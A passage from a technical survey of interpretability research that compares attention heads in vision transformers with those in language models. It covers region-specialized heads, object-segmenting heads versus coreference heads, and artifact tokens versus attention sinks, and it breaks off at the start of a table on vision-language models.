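However, there is more than one type of global head. On average, the late heads of DINO and MoCo attend to the middle of the image, where photographers tend to place the main object. The late heads of the supervised model and CLIP attend to scattered positions that repeat from head to head and have no obvious spatial meaning. Average attention distance is large for both groups, so although it shows that the objective changes how far heads attend, it doesn't show what they attend to.

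These results affect which models to compare across modalities. If BERT has local heads in its last layers and a supervised ViT has none, the cause may be that BERT was trained to fill in hidden tokens and the ViT to classify images. BEiT and MAE are fairer counterparts for BERT because they are also trained to fill in hidden parts of their input.

### Training heads to specialize by region

A more direct test is to keep the model and data the same, change only the loss, and see whether a new kind of head appears. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) does this with DINOv2, which trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network, a slowly updated copy of the student. Most heads in the last layer of the baseline model concentrated on the centre of the image, so the researchers added two losses to encourage different heads to cover different regions.

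Both losses start with a random box in a training image. For the inside-focus loss, the teacher receives only the part of the image inside the box, while the student receives the whole image. Of the 16 heads in the student's last layer, training keeps the five that attend most to the box, scales up their outputs and sets the outputs of the other 11 to zero. The loss then trains the student to match the teacher's output. For the outside-focus loss, the teacher receives the image with the box hidden, and the student uses the five heads that attend most to the area outside it. Neither loss requires labels or object locations.

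When attention was averaged over ImageNet's validation images, the new model's heads attended to different places, some near the centre and others towards the edges. Nozawa and colleagues measured the change with entropy, scaled so that perfectly even attention scores 1. Individual heads generally became more concentrated, with their average entropy falling from 0.884 to 0.749. The entropy of the attention averaged across all 16 heads hardly changed, from 0.927 to 0.917, so the heads had not all concentrated on the same place. The gap between the two measures, which indicates how much the heads differ, grew about fourfold.

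The specialization made attention maps alone better at separating objects from the background, raising their overlap with the correct regions from 63.7 to 67.3 per cent. But ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.6 to 81.8 per cent with a linear classifier, and from 81.7 to 80.3 per cent with a method that labels each image by its nearest neighbours. Nozawa and colleagues suggest that the original objective suits ImageNet better because its photographs usually show one main object near the centre. Training with the specialization also took almost twice as long.

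This is good evidence that a training objective can create a type of head. However, these losses select heads by where they attend, so they reward specialization by region quite directly. The result doesn't show that ordinary objectives work in the same way, or that an objective could produce any type of head a researcher wanted. The researchers couldn't choose which head would cover which region and could only find out after training. According to Nozawa and colleagues, heads in the ordinary DINOv2 model already specialize in different kinds of content, and their model keeps this specialization while also dividing the image by region.

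## Do object-segmenting heads correspond to entity and coreference heads?

Some heads in vision transformers attend almost entirely to one whole object, even though the model was trained without labels showing where objects are. Some heads in language models attend from one mention of a person or thing to another mention of it. Both kinds seem to pick out an entity, but a coreference head relates two particular tokens, while researchers usually find object heads by looking at what a single token, CLS, attends to. The match would be much closer if patches showing one dog attended to that dog and not to a second dog beside it.

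### Object outlines in DINO's attention

In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) introduced DINO and plotted the last layer's attention from the CLS token to the image patches. The maps often followed the outlines of objects, even though DINO was trained without labels. Different heads attended to different objects or parts, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes.

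DINO's loss compares the student's CLS output with the teacher's. The teacher receives only large crops of an image, while the student also receives small ones. CLS therefore learns to encode what a small crop shares with the larger scene, which in a typical photograph is often the main object.

To measure the match, Caron and colleagues turned each map into a mask by keeping the patches with the most attention, enough to hold 60 per cent of the total attention. They then compared the mask with the object's true outline by intersection over union (IoU), the number of patches in both divided by the number in either. If an object covers 50 patches and the mask has 40, of which 30 lie on the object, the IoU is 30/60, or 50 per cent.

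On the PASCAL VOC12 images, a small ViT with 16-pixel patches scored 45.9 per cent when trained with DINO, 27.3 when trained on labels and 22.0 with random weights. With 8-pixel patches, the scores were 44.7, 23.7 and 21.8. The random-weights scores are about what chance would give, since a mask scattered randomly over 60 per cent of an image has an IoU of about 21 per cent with an object that covers a quarter of it. The supervised models were barely better than chance. DINO's masks were much better but far from clean outlines, and Caron and colleagues point out that training does not optimize the maps to serve as masks.

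Three other self-supervised methods scored slightly higher than DINO, between 46.3 and 47.8 per cent, so the effect isn't specific to DINO's objective. The threshold used for the 16-pixel patches is unclear, because the appendix repeats their scores but gives the threshold as 80 per cent of the attention instead of 60.

### How early the objects appear

Caron and colleagues measured only the last layer, which makes supervised models look worse than they are. Walmer and colleagues applied the 60 per cent threshold at every layer of six ViTs, using 5,294 images with part-level outlines, and reported the best head in each layer. In all six models, overlap with the true object levelled off around layers 3 to 6. It then fell in the supervised model and CLIP, at about the depth where their heads begin to attend to scattered, repeating positions. One CLIP model with 32-pixel patches, from the larger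 set in the appendix, was an exception and kept much better masks in its later layers.

A supervised ViT has heads that separate the object from its background, but they are in the first half of the network. MoCo, MAE and BEiT also have heads whose masks are comparable with DINO's. All these scores are somewhat inflated because the best head in each layer was chosen using the true outlines.

Walmer and colleagues also made masks from the average attention of all the patches, and these were about as good as the masks from CLS. This matters for the comparison with coreference because the average map would be flat if every patch spread its attention evenly over its own region. For example, if an object covered 50 of the 196 patches, the 50 object patches would share 50 patches' worth of attention and the 146 background patches would share 146, so every patch would receive the same amount.

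An object-shaped average therefore suggests that background patches attend to the object too. But the object could also stand out if background patches gave much of their attention to CLS or to a few other patches.

### Comparing heads with human gaze

Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa (2024), in *Emergence of Human-Like Attention in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, asked whether these heads attend to the places where people look. They used 36 ViTs with 4, 8 or 12 layers, half trained with DINO and half on labels. They fed each model a 77-second video frame by frame and treated the peak of a head's CLS attention as its gaze. They measured how far each head's gaze path lay from the median path of 104 people who had watched the same video in an earlier study.

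For the five best heads in each model, every group of models was significantly further from the median than typically developing adults were, except the 12-layer DINO group (p = 0.10). This doesn't establish that the DINO heads match human gaze, because a non-significant difference is not evidence of equality and the comparison left out the other heads. The resemblance was also weaker for cartoons, and weaker still for nature films without human characters.

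Yamamoto and colleagues then took all 144 heads from the two layers closest to human gaze in the 8-layer DINO models and the corresponding two in the 12-layer ones, and clustered them by their attention maps. They found three groups:

- 24 heads that attend to faces
- 92 heads that attend to whole bodies
- 28 heads that attend to the background

The same division appeared in photographs of animals, from a macaque to a goldfish and a rhinoceros beetle.

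The face heads were closest to human gaze, but they were on faces for a median of 92 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for adults. They also did not reproduce a gaze pattern that requires distinguishing two people. In one clip, two boys talk to each other, and viewers' gaze moved between them four times. The face heads stayed mainly on the boy on the right, whose face was larger and turned to the camera. The models had no motion information, so the test was harder for them than for the viewers. Still, this is what one would expect from heads that attend to the most prominent face.

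### Heads that relate entities in text

Clark and colleagues tested BERT's heads on text in which annotators had marked every mention of each person or thing. When an entity had been mentioned before, they checked whether the main word of the new mention attended most to the main word of an earlier mention of it. The best head was right 65 per cent of the time. Choosing the nearest other mention was right 27 per cent of the time, choosing the nearest one with the same main word was right 52 per cent, and a simple rule-based system was right 69 per cent.

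The most relevant baseline is the 52 per cent accuracy reached by matching repeated words alone. The head beats it by 13 points, so it does more than match identical words. It may still rely on similarity, since Clark and colleagues suggest that it can match synonyms. The overall accuracy doesn't show whether the head could tell apart two different doctors in the same story.

Luger and colleagues found a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that also relates entities but attends to the one that doesn't belong. They wrote 185 sentences that list five cities and state that all are in one country, though one is not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head that ignored the relation would be expected to do this about 20 per cent of the time. They call this behaviour same-set suppression.

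The head's weights show that it picks out the foreign city by lowering the scores of the country's own cities, which leaves the foreign city with the highest score. Before the head's projections, the vectors of a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the projections, the average similarity between the country's query and its own cities' keys is −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities elsewhere.

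Luger and colleagues only partly understand this head, because many examples from ordinary text don't fit the pattern cleanly. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") attended to an unrelated word, "a", with a weight of 0.87. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity into the vector for "a". The same could happen in a ViT, where a patch of grass in a late layer may carry information about the dog next to it, so a head that attends to that patch may be responding to the dog rather than the grass.

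Both text heads respond to a pair of tokens. If a list contains Rome and four French cities, the same-set head should attend to Rome from "France", but not from "Italy". A CLS map can't show this dependence because CLS has only one query per image in each head, which gives a single ranking of the patches. The map can show that a head separates a dog from the grass, but not whether the head relates the dog's paw to that dog in particular.

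### Do patches attend to their own object?

Each patch has its own query, so the comparison should use attention between patches. In their work on multi-stage transformers, Li, Yang and colleagues also plotted DINO's last-layer attention for chosen patches, using the same 60 per cent threshold. They report that DINO's heads tended to pick out the foreground object whether the chosen patch was on the object or in the background. They think this is because differently altered copies of an image have the main object in common.

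A coreference head shouldn't behave this way. The language equivalent would be a head in which every word of a sentence, including "the" and "yesterday", attended to the main character. The observation fits Walmer and colleagues' finding that the average patch produces much the same mask as CLS.

However, Li, Yang and colleagues judged the maps by eye and gave no measurements. In their appendix, Caron and colleagues show last-layer maps for several reference points in each image and conclude, to the contrary, that the network can separate objects. The two sets of examples may differ because one emphasizes images with a single main object, or because the models used different patch sizes, but there are too few examples to tell which explanation is right.

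### Object binding in pretrained ViTs

The best evidence in favour of the analogy comes from what patches encode. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained small classifiers, called probes, to judge whether two patches belong to the same object. Their most successful probe takes the patches' vectors x and y and computes

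P(same object) = σ(xᵀ W₁ᵀ W₂ y + b)

where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and W₁ and W₂ project the vectors into a smaller space. Apart from σ and the constant b, this has the same form as an attention score, so a head could in principle use the same information to decide where to attend.

With DINOv2-Large, the probe correctly classified 90.2 per cent of patch pairs as coming from the same object or different ones. Labelling every pair "different" would have been right for 72.6 per cent, since most pairs come from different objects. A supervised ViT reached 84.2 per cent and CLIP 82.9, but MAE reached only 76.3.

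In the survey by Walmer and colleagues, MAE's masks were comparable with DINO's, and larger versions of MAE followed the same trend. But MAE's low score shows that its patches carry little decodable information about which of them share an object, so a good mask is poor evidence that a model distinguishes one object from another.

Li, Salehi and colleagues also tested whether the signal reflects more than an object's class. A probe that assigned each patch to a class and then compared the classes did worse than the pairwise probe. In a test image with three red cars and a red boat, the middle layers of DINOv2 increasingly separated the cars from one another, but the later layers grouped them together. If this holds more widely, the last layer, where Caron and colleagues found their maps, is a bad place to look for heads that track individual objects.

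In another experiment, Li, Salehi and colleagues used four identical cars. They subtracted the vectors of one car's patches from those of the matching patches on the other three, and the differences formed three separate clusters. The clusters could reflect a code for each object, but they could also mostly reflect location, since the cars were in different places. The researchers count position as part of the binding signal and suggest that the network uses it to tell similar objects apart.

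Whether heads use the signal is much less certain. In DINOv2's middle layers, the correlation between attention weights and the probe's same-object scores was 0.163 in one case and 0.201 in another, which is 3 or 4 per cent of the variation. Proximity could explain some of this, because nearby patches are more likely both to belong to the same object and to attend to each other. A correlation of this size doesn't establish Li, Salehi and colleagues' conclusion that the signal "actively guides attention".

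They did intervene on the signal itself, by taking the part of each patch's vector that the probe reads at layer 18 and shuffling it among the image's patches. A measure of how well the model outlines individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent, and DINO's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. So later computation depends on something in that part of the vector. The shuffle changed the patches' vectors and not any head, so it doesn't identify a head that reads the information.

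### Two objects of the same class

Coreference is hardest when a text contains two people who fit the same description. Singal (2026) examined the visual version of this problem in the preprint *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, using similar probes on DINOv2 and DINOv3. The probes were 12 to 13 points less accurate at separating patches from two objects of the same class than patches from objects of different classes. The gap remained when he compared only pairs at similar distances (12.6 points) or objects of similar size (13.1 points).

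Visual similarity explains only part of this. A classifier that used just the similarity of the two vectors had a gap of 5 to 6 points. On a second dataset, COCO, the gap was 10.5 points overall but 27.8 for objects smaller than 24 patches.

Singal also found that the signal weakens with distance. For two patches of the same object, d patches apart, he fitted the curve

P(same | d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

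in which a sets the size of the fall, λ how quickly it happens, and c the level that remains at long range. With DINOv3 on COCO, the probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The training set contained equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so 0.44 leans slightly towards "different". The fitted values of λ and c were about 5.5 patches and 0.43.

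Singal interprets the same-object signal that remains at long range as information about class, because it tends to rise and fall with the same-class gap across layers. He treats this evidence as illustrative because it covers only four layers per model. If he is right, much of the same-object signal reflects proximity and continuity at short range and shared class at long range. A coreference head needs more information than that, because a pronoun may refer to a person mentioned several sentences back rather than the nearest one.

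His results make a visual coreference head less likely but don't rule one out, because the probes work well above chance on many pairs and a single head could be more selective than the full vector suggests. Vision and language models might also mark which pieces belong together in a similar way, even if the heads that read those marks have little in common. Li, Salehi and colleagues point to earlier work on language models, which found that a low-dimensional code links a person to an attribute, such as Alice to living in Shanghai, and that editing the code can swap the links.

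### An experiment with two dogs

We lack measurements of how individual heads attend to images with two objects of the same class. In a photograph of two dogs on grass, three kinds of head would each attend differently.

| Patch whose attention is measured | Head that attends to what is prominent | Head that matches by class | Head that tracks objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the left dog | The more prominent dog | Both dogs | The left dog |
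| On the right dog | The more prominent dog | Both dogs | The right dog |
| On the grass | The more prominent dog | Grass | Grass |

CLS maps leave out all three rows, so they can't distinguish these heads. Li, Yang and colleagues' observation about background patches fits the first kind of head, and the grouping of cars in DINOv2's late layers fits the second.

A head that attends mainly to nearby patches could be mistaken for an object-tracking head, since most of a patch's neighbours belong to the same object. The comparison should use patches near the border between two touching dogs, where patches on either dog are equally far away. The dogs should also look alike, or be copies of the same dog, so that a head can't distinguish them by colour or texture. Language heads need a similar test, using a passage with two doctors in which context determines which one a later mention refers to.

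If some heads preferred the patch's own dog under these conditions, the next step would be to block their attention between patches of the same dog. If the model then became worse at telling which dog wore the collar, and blocking the same number of other patch pairs at the same distances did less harm, that would be good evidence for a visual counterpart to coreference heads. If every head either treated the two dogs alike or attended from all patches to the more prominent one, the analogy would fail for that model, even if its CLS maps outlined objects well.

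## Are artifact tokens in vision transformers the same thing as attention sinks in language models?

CLS attention maps outline objects much less cleanly in DINOv2 than in its predecessor, DINO. Some of the strongest attention in DINOv2 falls on a few scattered patches of plain background, whose vectors are abnormally large. Researchers call these artifact tokens. Similarly, many heads in language models give most of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever that token is. The two cases are most alike in how such tokens are used when a head has no useful information to add, and least alike in what the tokens can store.

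### Two discoveries in September 2023

Vig, as well as Clark and colleagues, had already seen heads in text models fall back on a default token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named such tokens "attention sinks" in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, while trying to make language models handle endless text, such as a day-long chat. A model stores the keys and values of the tokens it has read, so its memory use grows with the text. The obvious remedy is to keep only the most recent keys and values.

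That remedy failed badly when Llama-2-13B read a book with only the latest 1,024 tokens stored, giving a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning. In the related Llama-2-7B, heads above the two lowest layers attended heavily to the first token.

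In the same month, *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) investigated why a method that finds objects in DINO's features did poorly with DINOv2. In a large DINOv2 model, the researchers found that 2.37 per cent of patch tokens had a norm (vector length) above 150, while most were below 100. They also found such outliers in a supervised ViT and in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, but not in DINO.

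They fixed this by training the model with a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image and are left out of the final output. The outliers then disappeared from the patches. DINOv2's scores rose from 46.6 to 47.9 for segmentation on ADE and from 35.3 to 55.4 for object discovery on one dataset. However, OpenCLIP's object-discovery score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1.

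Xiao and colleagues tried much the same thing with text. They trained small language models with a learned extra token at the start of every sample. These models had to keep only that token, while ordinary models had to keep several.

### Why softmax produces sinks

Xiao and colleagues attribute sinks to the softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to one even when no token matches. Suppose a head can attend to three tokens: a sink with the value vector (0.1, 0), token A with (4, 2) and token B with (−2, 6). When the current token matches neither A nor B, the scores might be 6 for the sink, 1 for A and 0 for B. The softmax turns these into weights of about 0.991, 0.007 and 0.002. The head's output is then about (0.12, 0.03), which hardly changes the current token's vector. If the current token matches A, and A's score rises to 9, the same head gives A 95 per cent of the attention and its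 output is close to A's value.

Without the sink, the scores of 1 and 0 would become weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The head would write (2.39, 3.08), a vector about 30 times as long as the one it writes with the sink, even though there was no match.

A strong sink has to have a small value if the head is to stay silent. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a limit on its size. If a head gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention and its output is no longer than δ, then the length of the sink's value satisfies

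‖v_sink‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

where V is the length of the longest value. With 99 per cent of the attention on the sink, V = 5 and δ = 0.1, the sink's value can be no longer than about 0.15.

However, a head can attend just as strongly to a token whose value vector has an ordinary length, in which case it adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends there. Fesser and colleagues call this broadcast. They call the case where the head adds almost nothing a NOP, after the computing instruction that does nothing. Both appear as a vertical stripe on an attention map, so telling them apart requires checking the values and outputs.

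Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in the largest DINOv2 model. Many sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, as a NOP requires. Others, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and added almost the same vector at every position. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) describes near-zero values as the usual finding for sinks in language models, and says that a vision-language model inherits this text sink from its language model.

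### Which token becomes the sink, and when

In GPT-style models, the causal mask favours the first token because it is the only token that all the others can attend to. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) describe another effect of the mask in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention layer applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text. They argue that this steers almost any first token towards the same internal state. In seven Llama and Qwen models, over 98 per cent of the vocabulary developed the extreme values typical of sinks when placed first, but rarely did so later in the text.

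A standard ViT has no mask that favours one position, and Darcet and colleagues found that a patch's content largely determines whether it becomes an outlier. At the start of the network, the patches that later became outliers were very similar to their four neighbours, so the model could discard the information in them with little effect.

In text, the counterparts to these redundant patches are tokens with little meaning, rather than the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break also becomes a sink, and in Mixtral so do some words such as "and" and "of". Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, suggest that the model can store constants in such tokens without losing much information. Darcet and colleagues give a similar explanation for plain background patches.

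Not all language models have a fixed sink at the first position. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes sinks in diffusion language models, which attend in both directions and refine a whole text over several steps. These sinks often move from one token to another between steps. Conversely, ViTs can have a fixed sink in some of their layers. In two DINOv2 models and one OpenCLIP model, Fesser and colleagues found that the main sink was CLS in early layers and patches in later ones.

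These tokens also form at different depths. The extreme values appear in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B's 32 layers, but artifact tokens in the 40-layer DINOv2 model separate from other patches only around layer 15. A plausible reason is that a language model can recognize the first token almost immediately, while a ViT has to compare patches before it can tell which are redundant. Sun, Chen and colleagues also think that a language model needs its first layers to pass on a token's meaning before it can reuse that token.

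Artifact tokens appeared in DINOv2 after about a third of training, and Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* that sinks in language models also emerge only after sufficient training. Model size has a less consistent effect. DINOv2 developed artifact tokens only in ViT-Large and bigger models, whereas OpenCLIP and the supervised ViT had them at ViT-Base size. GPT-2 small, which has the same shape as ViT-Base, has a first-token sink.

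### Massive activations in a few dimensions

Sink tokens often have a few very large numbers in their vectors. Sun, Chen and colleagues call a number a massive activation if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude or more. In LLaMA2-7B, a short text has at most four of them among some 40,000 numbers, always in dimensions 1415 and 2533 of the token's vector. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2.

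ViTs also have massive activations, though less often than language models. According to Sun, Chen and colleagues, these activations tend to occupy fixed dimensions, as they do in language models, but appear on different patches in different images.

An MLP can produce the extreme activations in both kinds of model. In language models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced them mainly to one or two early MLP blocks, which write extreme values that persist until late blocks cancel them. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar source in OpenCLIP's ViT-Base. The outlier patches appear after the MLP in layer 6, where fewer than ten "register neurons" are consistently very active on them, and the CLS token then attends strongly to these patches. Copying the neurons' highest activity to another patch and setting it to zero elsewhere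 moved the outlier to whichever patch the researchers chose. Doing the same with random neurons had little effect.

Normalization explains how a few huge values in a token's vector can attract attention. Most current language models rescale each token's vector before every attention layer. If two tokens have the vectors (2000, 1500, 3, −1) and (2000, 1500, −2, 4), scaling them to length one turns both into (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) to two decimal places. The differences between the tokens almost vanish, so their keys are nearly the same in every text, and a head can learn queries that match this constant key by default.

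Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested whether massive activations cause sinks by training a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then repeating the training with one design choice changed. The sink ratio in the table is roughly the share of heads that attend heavily to a sink.

| Training or design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: normalize each block's input (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
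| Normalize each block's output as well | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Squash each number separately instead of normalizing | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Standard, but train only on predictions at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

In the three altered designs, the extreme values shrink by 86 to 98 per cent, but the sinks remain. In the last row, there are far fewer sinks and the values are ten times as large. The two can therefore occur separately, and their overlap in standard models comes from the pre-norm design. The first token was still the sink in the squashing design, so the model must give that token a distinctive key in some other way.

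This complicates the comparison with ViTs because researchers usually identify text sinks by attention and artifact tokens by norm. A ViT could have sinks without large norms, so DINO's heads may use sinks even though DINO lacks outlier patches. Whether a model has outliers also depends on the cutoff. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the top 2 per cent of norms in each model as outliers, so it will find some in any model.

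Thresholds on attention don't transfer well either. The survey by Su and colleagues describes a rule that counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds the average by a large factor, such as 1,000. Each token's attention weights sum to one, so the average total received is also one. In a ViT with 197 tokens, a token can receive at most 197 times the average, so none could count as a sink at a factor of 1,000.

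### What a sink token stores

Darcet and colleagues tested what artifact tokens contain by training linear classifiers on single tokens from DINOv2. The classifiers predicted the correct image position for 41.7 per cent of ordinary patch tokens, but only 22.8 per cent of artifact tokens. Artifact tokens also gave worse reconstructions of the pixels in their patches.

Artifact tokens were much more useful for questions about the whole image. A classifier given a single artifact token identified the type of aircraft in a photograph 79.1 per cent of the time, compared with 17.1 per cent for an ordinary patch token and 87.3 per cent for the CLS token. On ImageNet, the gap between artifact and ordinary tokens was only 3.2 points. Jiang and colleagues found a larger ImageNet gap in another DINOv2 model, with 84.5 per cent accuracy from an artifact token and 73.3 per cent from a patch at the centre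 of the image.

Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses redundant patches to store and process global information. Sun, Chen and colleagues disagree, and interpret both artifact tokens and registers as fixed biases, constants that the network needs regardless of the image. Their best evidence comes from language models. When they set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to their average over many texts, the model's mean accuracy on five tasks was almost unchanged, at 68.94 per cent.

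The two views are compatible if heads use only part of what the token contains. A classifier can show that the token contains information about the image, but not that later layers use it. The swap tests by Fesser and colleagues come closer to measuring use. Replacing the value of a broadcast sink with that of another sink changed the final patch vectors much less than replacing it with an ordinary token's value. This would be expected if much of what a sink broadcasts is common to all sinks.

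Jiang and colleagues support the bias view by comparing the effects of different numbers of registers. Adding one register or five produced almost the same update to the other tokens, with a cosine similarity of 0.985. But they didn't vary the image in this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the update depends on the image. One artificial token reproduced the effect of four registers learned in training less closely, with a similarity of 0.834, so trained registers may do more than supply a constant.

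The first token of a causal language model can't hold a summary of the text, because it never attends to the tokens after it. A later full stop could hold a summary of what came before, and a SEP token in BERT could hold a summary of the entire input. Testing those tokens with the same classifiers would be a fairer comparison with artifact tokens than testing the first token.

A patch seems to lose its own content when it becomes an outlier. Jiang and colleagues used this to defend CLIP against misleading text on objects, such as the wrong name on a piece of fruit. When they moved the outliers onto the patches showing the text, the rate of successful attacks fell from 50.5 to 7.5 per cent, about as much as when the text was painted over.

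### Removing the sink

Removing sinks or their massive activations damages both kinds of model. The published drop is larger for text, but the tasks and interventions differ too much to show that text models depend on sinks more. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, its mean accuracy fell from 68.95 to 36.75 per cent, while setting four median-sized activations to zero did no harm. When Jiang and colleagues silenced the register neurons in OpenCLIP, its zero-shot ImageNet accuracy dropped by about 20 per cent.

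Jiang and colleagues avoided the loss by moving the outlier to an extra token that started as all zeros. This "test-time register" preserved OpenCLIP's accuracy and raised DINOv2's object-discovery score on one dataset from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of a version trained with registers. So the model needs the large values, but they don't have to be on a patch. The researchers also propose a preliminary method that gives each head an additional key and value instead of adding a token.

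Masking a sink token can produce another one. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, found about two or three massive tokens per image in ViTs such as CLIP and DINOv2. In CLIP's ViT-Large, they masked the strongest sink from layer 9 onward, reran the network to layer 13, and repeated. Each time, an ordinary-looking patch became massive and replaced it as a sink. The substitutes emerged in a rough order, each appearing only after enough of those ahead of it had been masked. Lu and colleagues call these dormant substitutes "artifact tokens", while Darcet and colleagues use "artifacts" for the patches that are already outliers.

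Language models also appear to replace a lost sink with another token. Xiao and colleagues saw the collapse when they deleted the first tokens' keys and values but kept those already computed for later tokens. A slower method, which reprocesses the most recent stretch of text from scratch for every new token, keeps perplexity low even though the original first tokens are gone. This is probably because whichever token now comes first becomes the new sink, as the vocabulary test by Sun, Canziani and colleagues suggests. Redundancy seems to determine which patch becomes the replacement in a ViT, while in a causal language model it is mostly position.

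### Resting heads and sink tokens

An artifact token is a patch token with an unusual vector. A sink is any token on which many heads concentrate their attention, so an artifact token can be a sink, as can CLS, a register or the first token of a text. A sink head is an attention head that often attends to a sink, usually because it has nothing to contribute.

This makes "sink head" a poor name for a type. According to the survey, the first token receives the most attention in 98 per cent of heads in LLaMA and other widely used language models, so the category would include almost every head. Many of these heads also have other functions. Induction heads, for example, attend to the first token only when they find no match, much as offset heads in a ViT can attend to CLS at the edge of the grid.

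The share of inputs on which a head has an attention sink is a more useful measure, because researchers can compare it across modalities. This share varies widely between heads. In DINOv2's ViT-Large, Fesser and colleagues found that some heads had a sink on nearly 80 per cent of images, while neighbouring heads never had one.

The best direct comparison comes from giving heads another way to output almost nothing. A gate multiplies a head's output by a number that depends on the current token, so the head can bring its output close to zero without a sink. In the language models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained, adding such gates to the attention layers cut the sink ratio from 46.0 per cent to as little as 4.5 per cent, with almost no change in perplexity. In ViTs, Fesser and colleagues report that gates removed the NOP-like sinks they could detect but increased the number of broadcast-like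 ones. Sinks that let a head do nothing therefore respond to the same change in both modalities, which is good evidence that they serve the same function in both, while broadcasting appears to serve a different one.

In a DINOv2 model trained with registers, the registers absorbed most of the attention that had gone to sink patches and CLS. Most of the register sinks had very small value vectors, and a smaller group broadcast ones of ordinary size. Registers therefore move both functions to new tokens, as Su and colleagues also conclude, but the heads still need a sink.

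Heads may still need to be inactive for different reasons in text and images. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that sink heads in language models attend mainly to nearby tokens when they are active, and argue that sinks help them ignore distant text. The last row of the table supports this, since sinks became much rarer when the model was trained only on predictions with a long context. A sink helps by keeping the head inactive when no nearby token is useful. It can't by itself make a head prefer nearby tokens, because it takes attention from near and distant tokens in the same proportion.

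This explanation is harder to apply to ViTs. A language model learns to predict from contexts of one to thousands of earlier tokens, whereas a ViT usually sees a complete grid, though methods such as DINO also use small crops. If short contexts make sinks common in language models, the sinks in ViTs must have another cause. Training otherwise identical ViTs, some on grids of a fixed size and others on grids of widely varying size, would show whether context length matters for images too.

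## When a vision encoder feeds a language model, whose attention sinks appear?

A vision-language model (VLM) joins two transformers that can each form attention sinks. The vision encoder, usually a ViT, turns the image into patch tokens. A small network called a projector converts these to the language model's vector size, and the language model reads them in one sequence with the text. If an image token attracts a lot of attention in the language model, the encoder may have produced an abnormal vector for it, or the language model may have turned an ordinary image token into a sink.

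### Finding sinks among image tokens

*See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) begins with attention maps from LLaVA-1.5-7B, a VLM with a CLIP encoder and a language model derived from LLaMA2-7B. When the model processed the word "knife" or "cup", it also attended to a few unrelated patches, the same ones for both words. The vectors for these patches had massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533, the two already known from LLaMA2-7B. So did the start-of-text token, the model's best-known text sink.

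To detect such tokens, Kang and colleagues compare the sink dimensions with the size of the whole vector:

φ(x) = max |x_s| / √((1/D) Σ x_d²)

The maximum is over the sink dimensions s, and the sum is over all D dimensions. A token counts as a sink if φ is at least 20. In LLaMA2-7B, which has 4,096 dimensions, this means one sink dimension must account for at least 400/4096, or about 10 per cent, of the vector's squared length. If all the entries were equally large, each would account for 0.02 per cent.

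The sink dimensions differ between language models; in Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, they are 458 and 2570. In every VLM that Kang and colleagues examined, the image sinks used the same dimensions as the base language model, and multimodal training had not changed them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the massive activations appear at layer 2, as they do in LLaMA2-7B. The language model therefore seems to create these sinks with the mechanism it already used for text. But the score only detects sinks that use the listed dimensions, so it would miss any that the encoder marks in another way.

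Blocking the text tokens' attention to the image sinks had little effect on accuracy, while blocking the same number of random image tokens lowered it significantly. Most sinks were in the background (90.5 per cent on one dataset and 93.7 per cent on another), but so were most image tokens (82.9 and 90.5 per cent). Background location alone can't explain which patches become sinks, and Kang and colleagues leave that question open.

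### Ten models, two with the same encoder

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* compares ten VLMs on V*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in large photographs. It counts an image token as a sink if the token lies outside the box around the object the question is about and receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if the question's attention to the image were spread evenly. The table gives the sinks' highest share of the attention to the image in any layer after the first quarter, along with accuracy before and after the researchers edited the model to remove its image sinks.

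| VLM | Language model | Sinks' share | Accuracy before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
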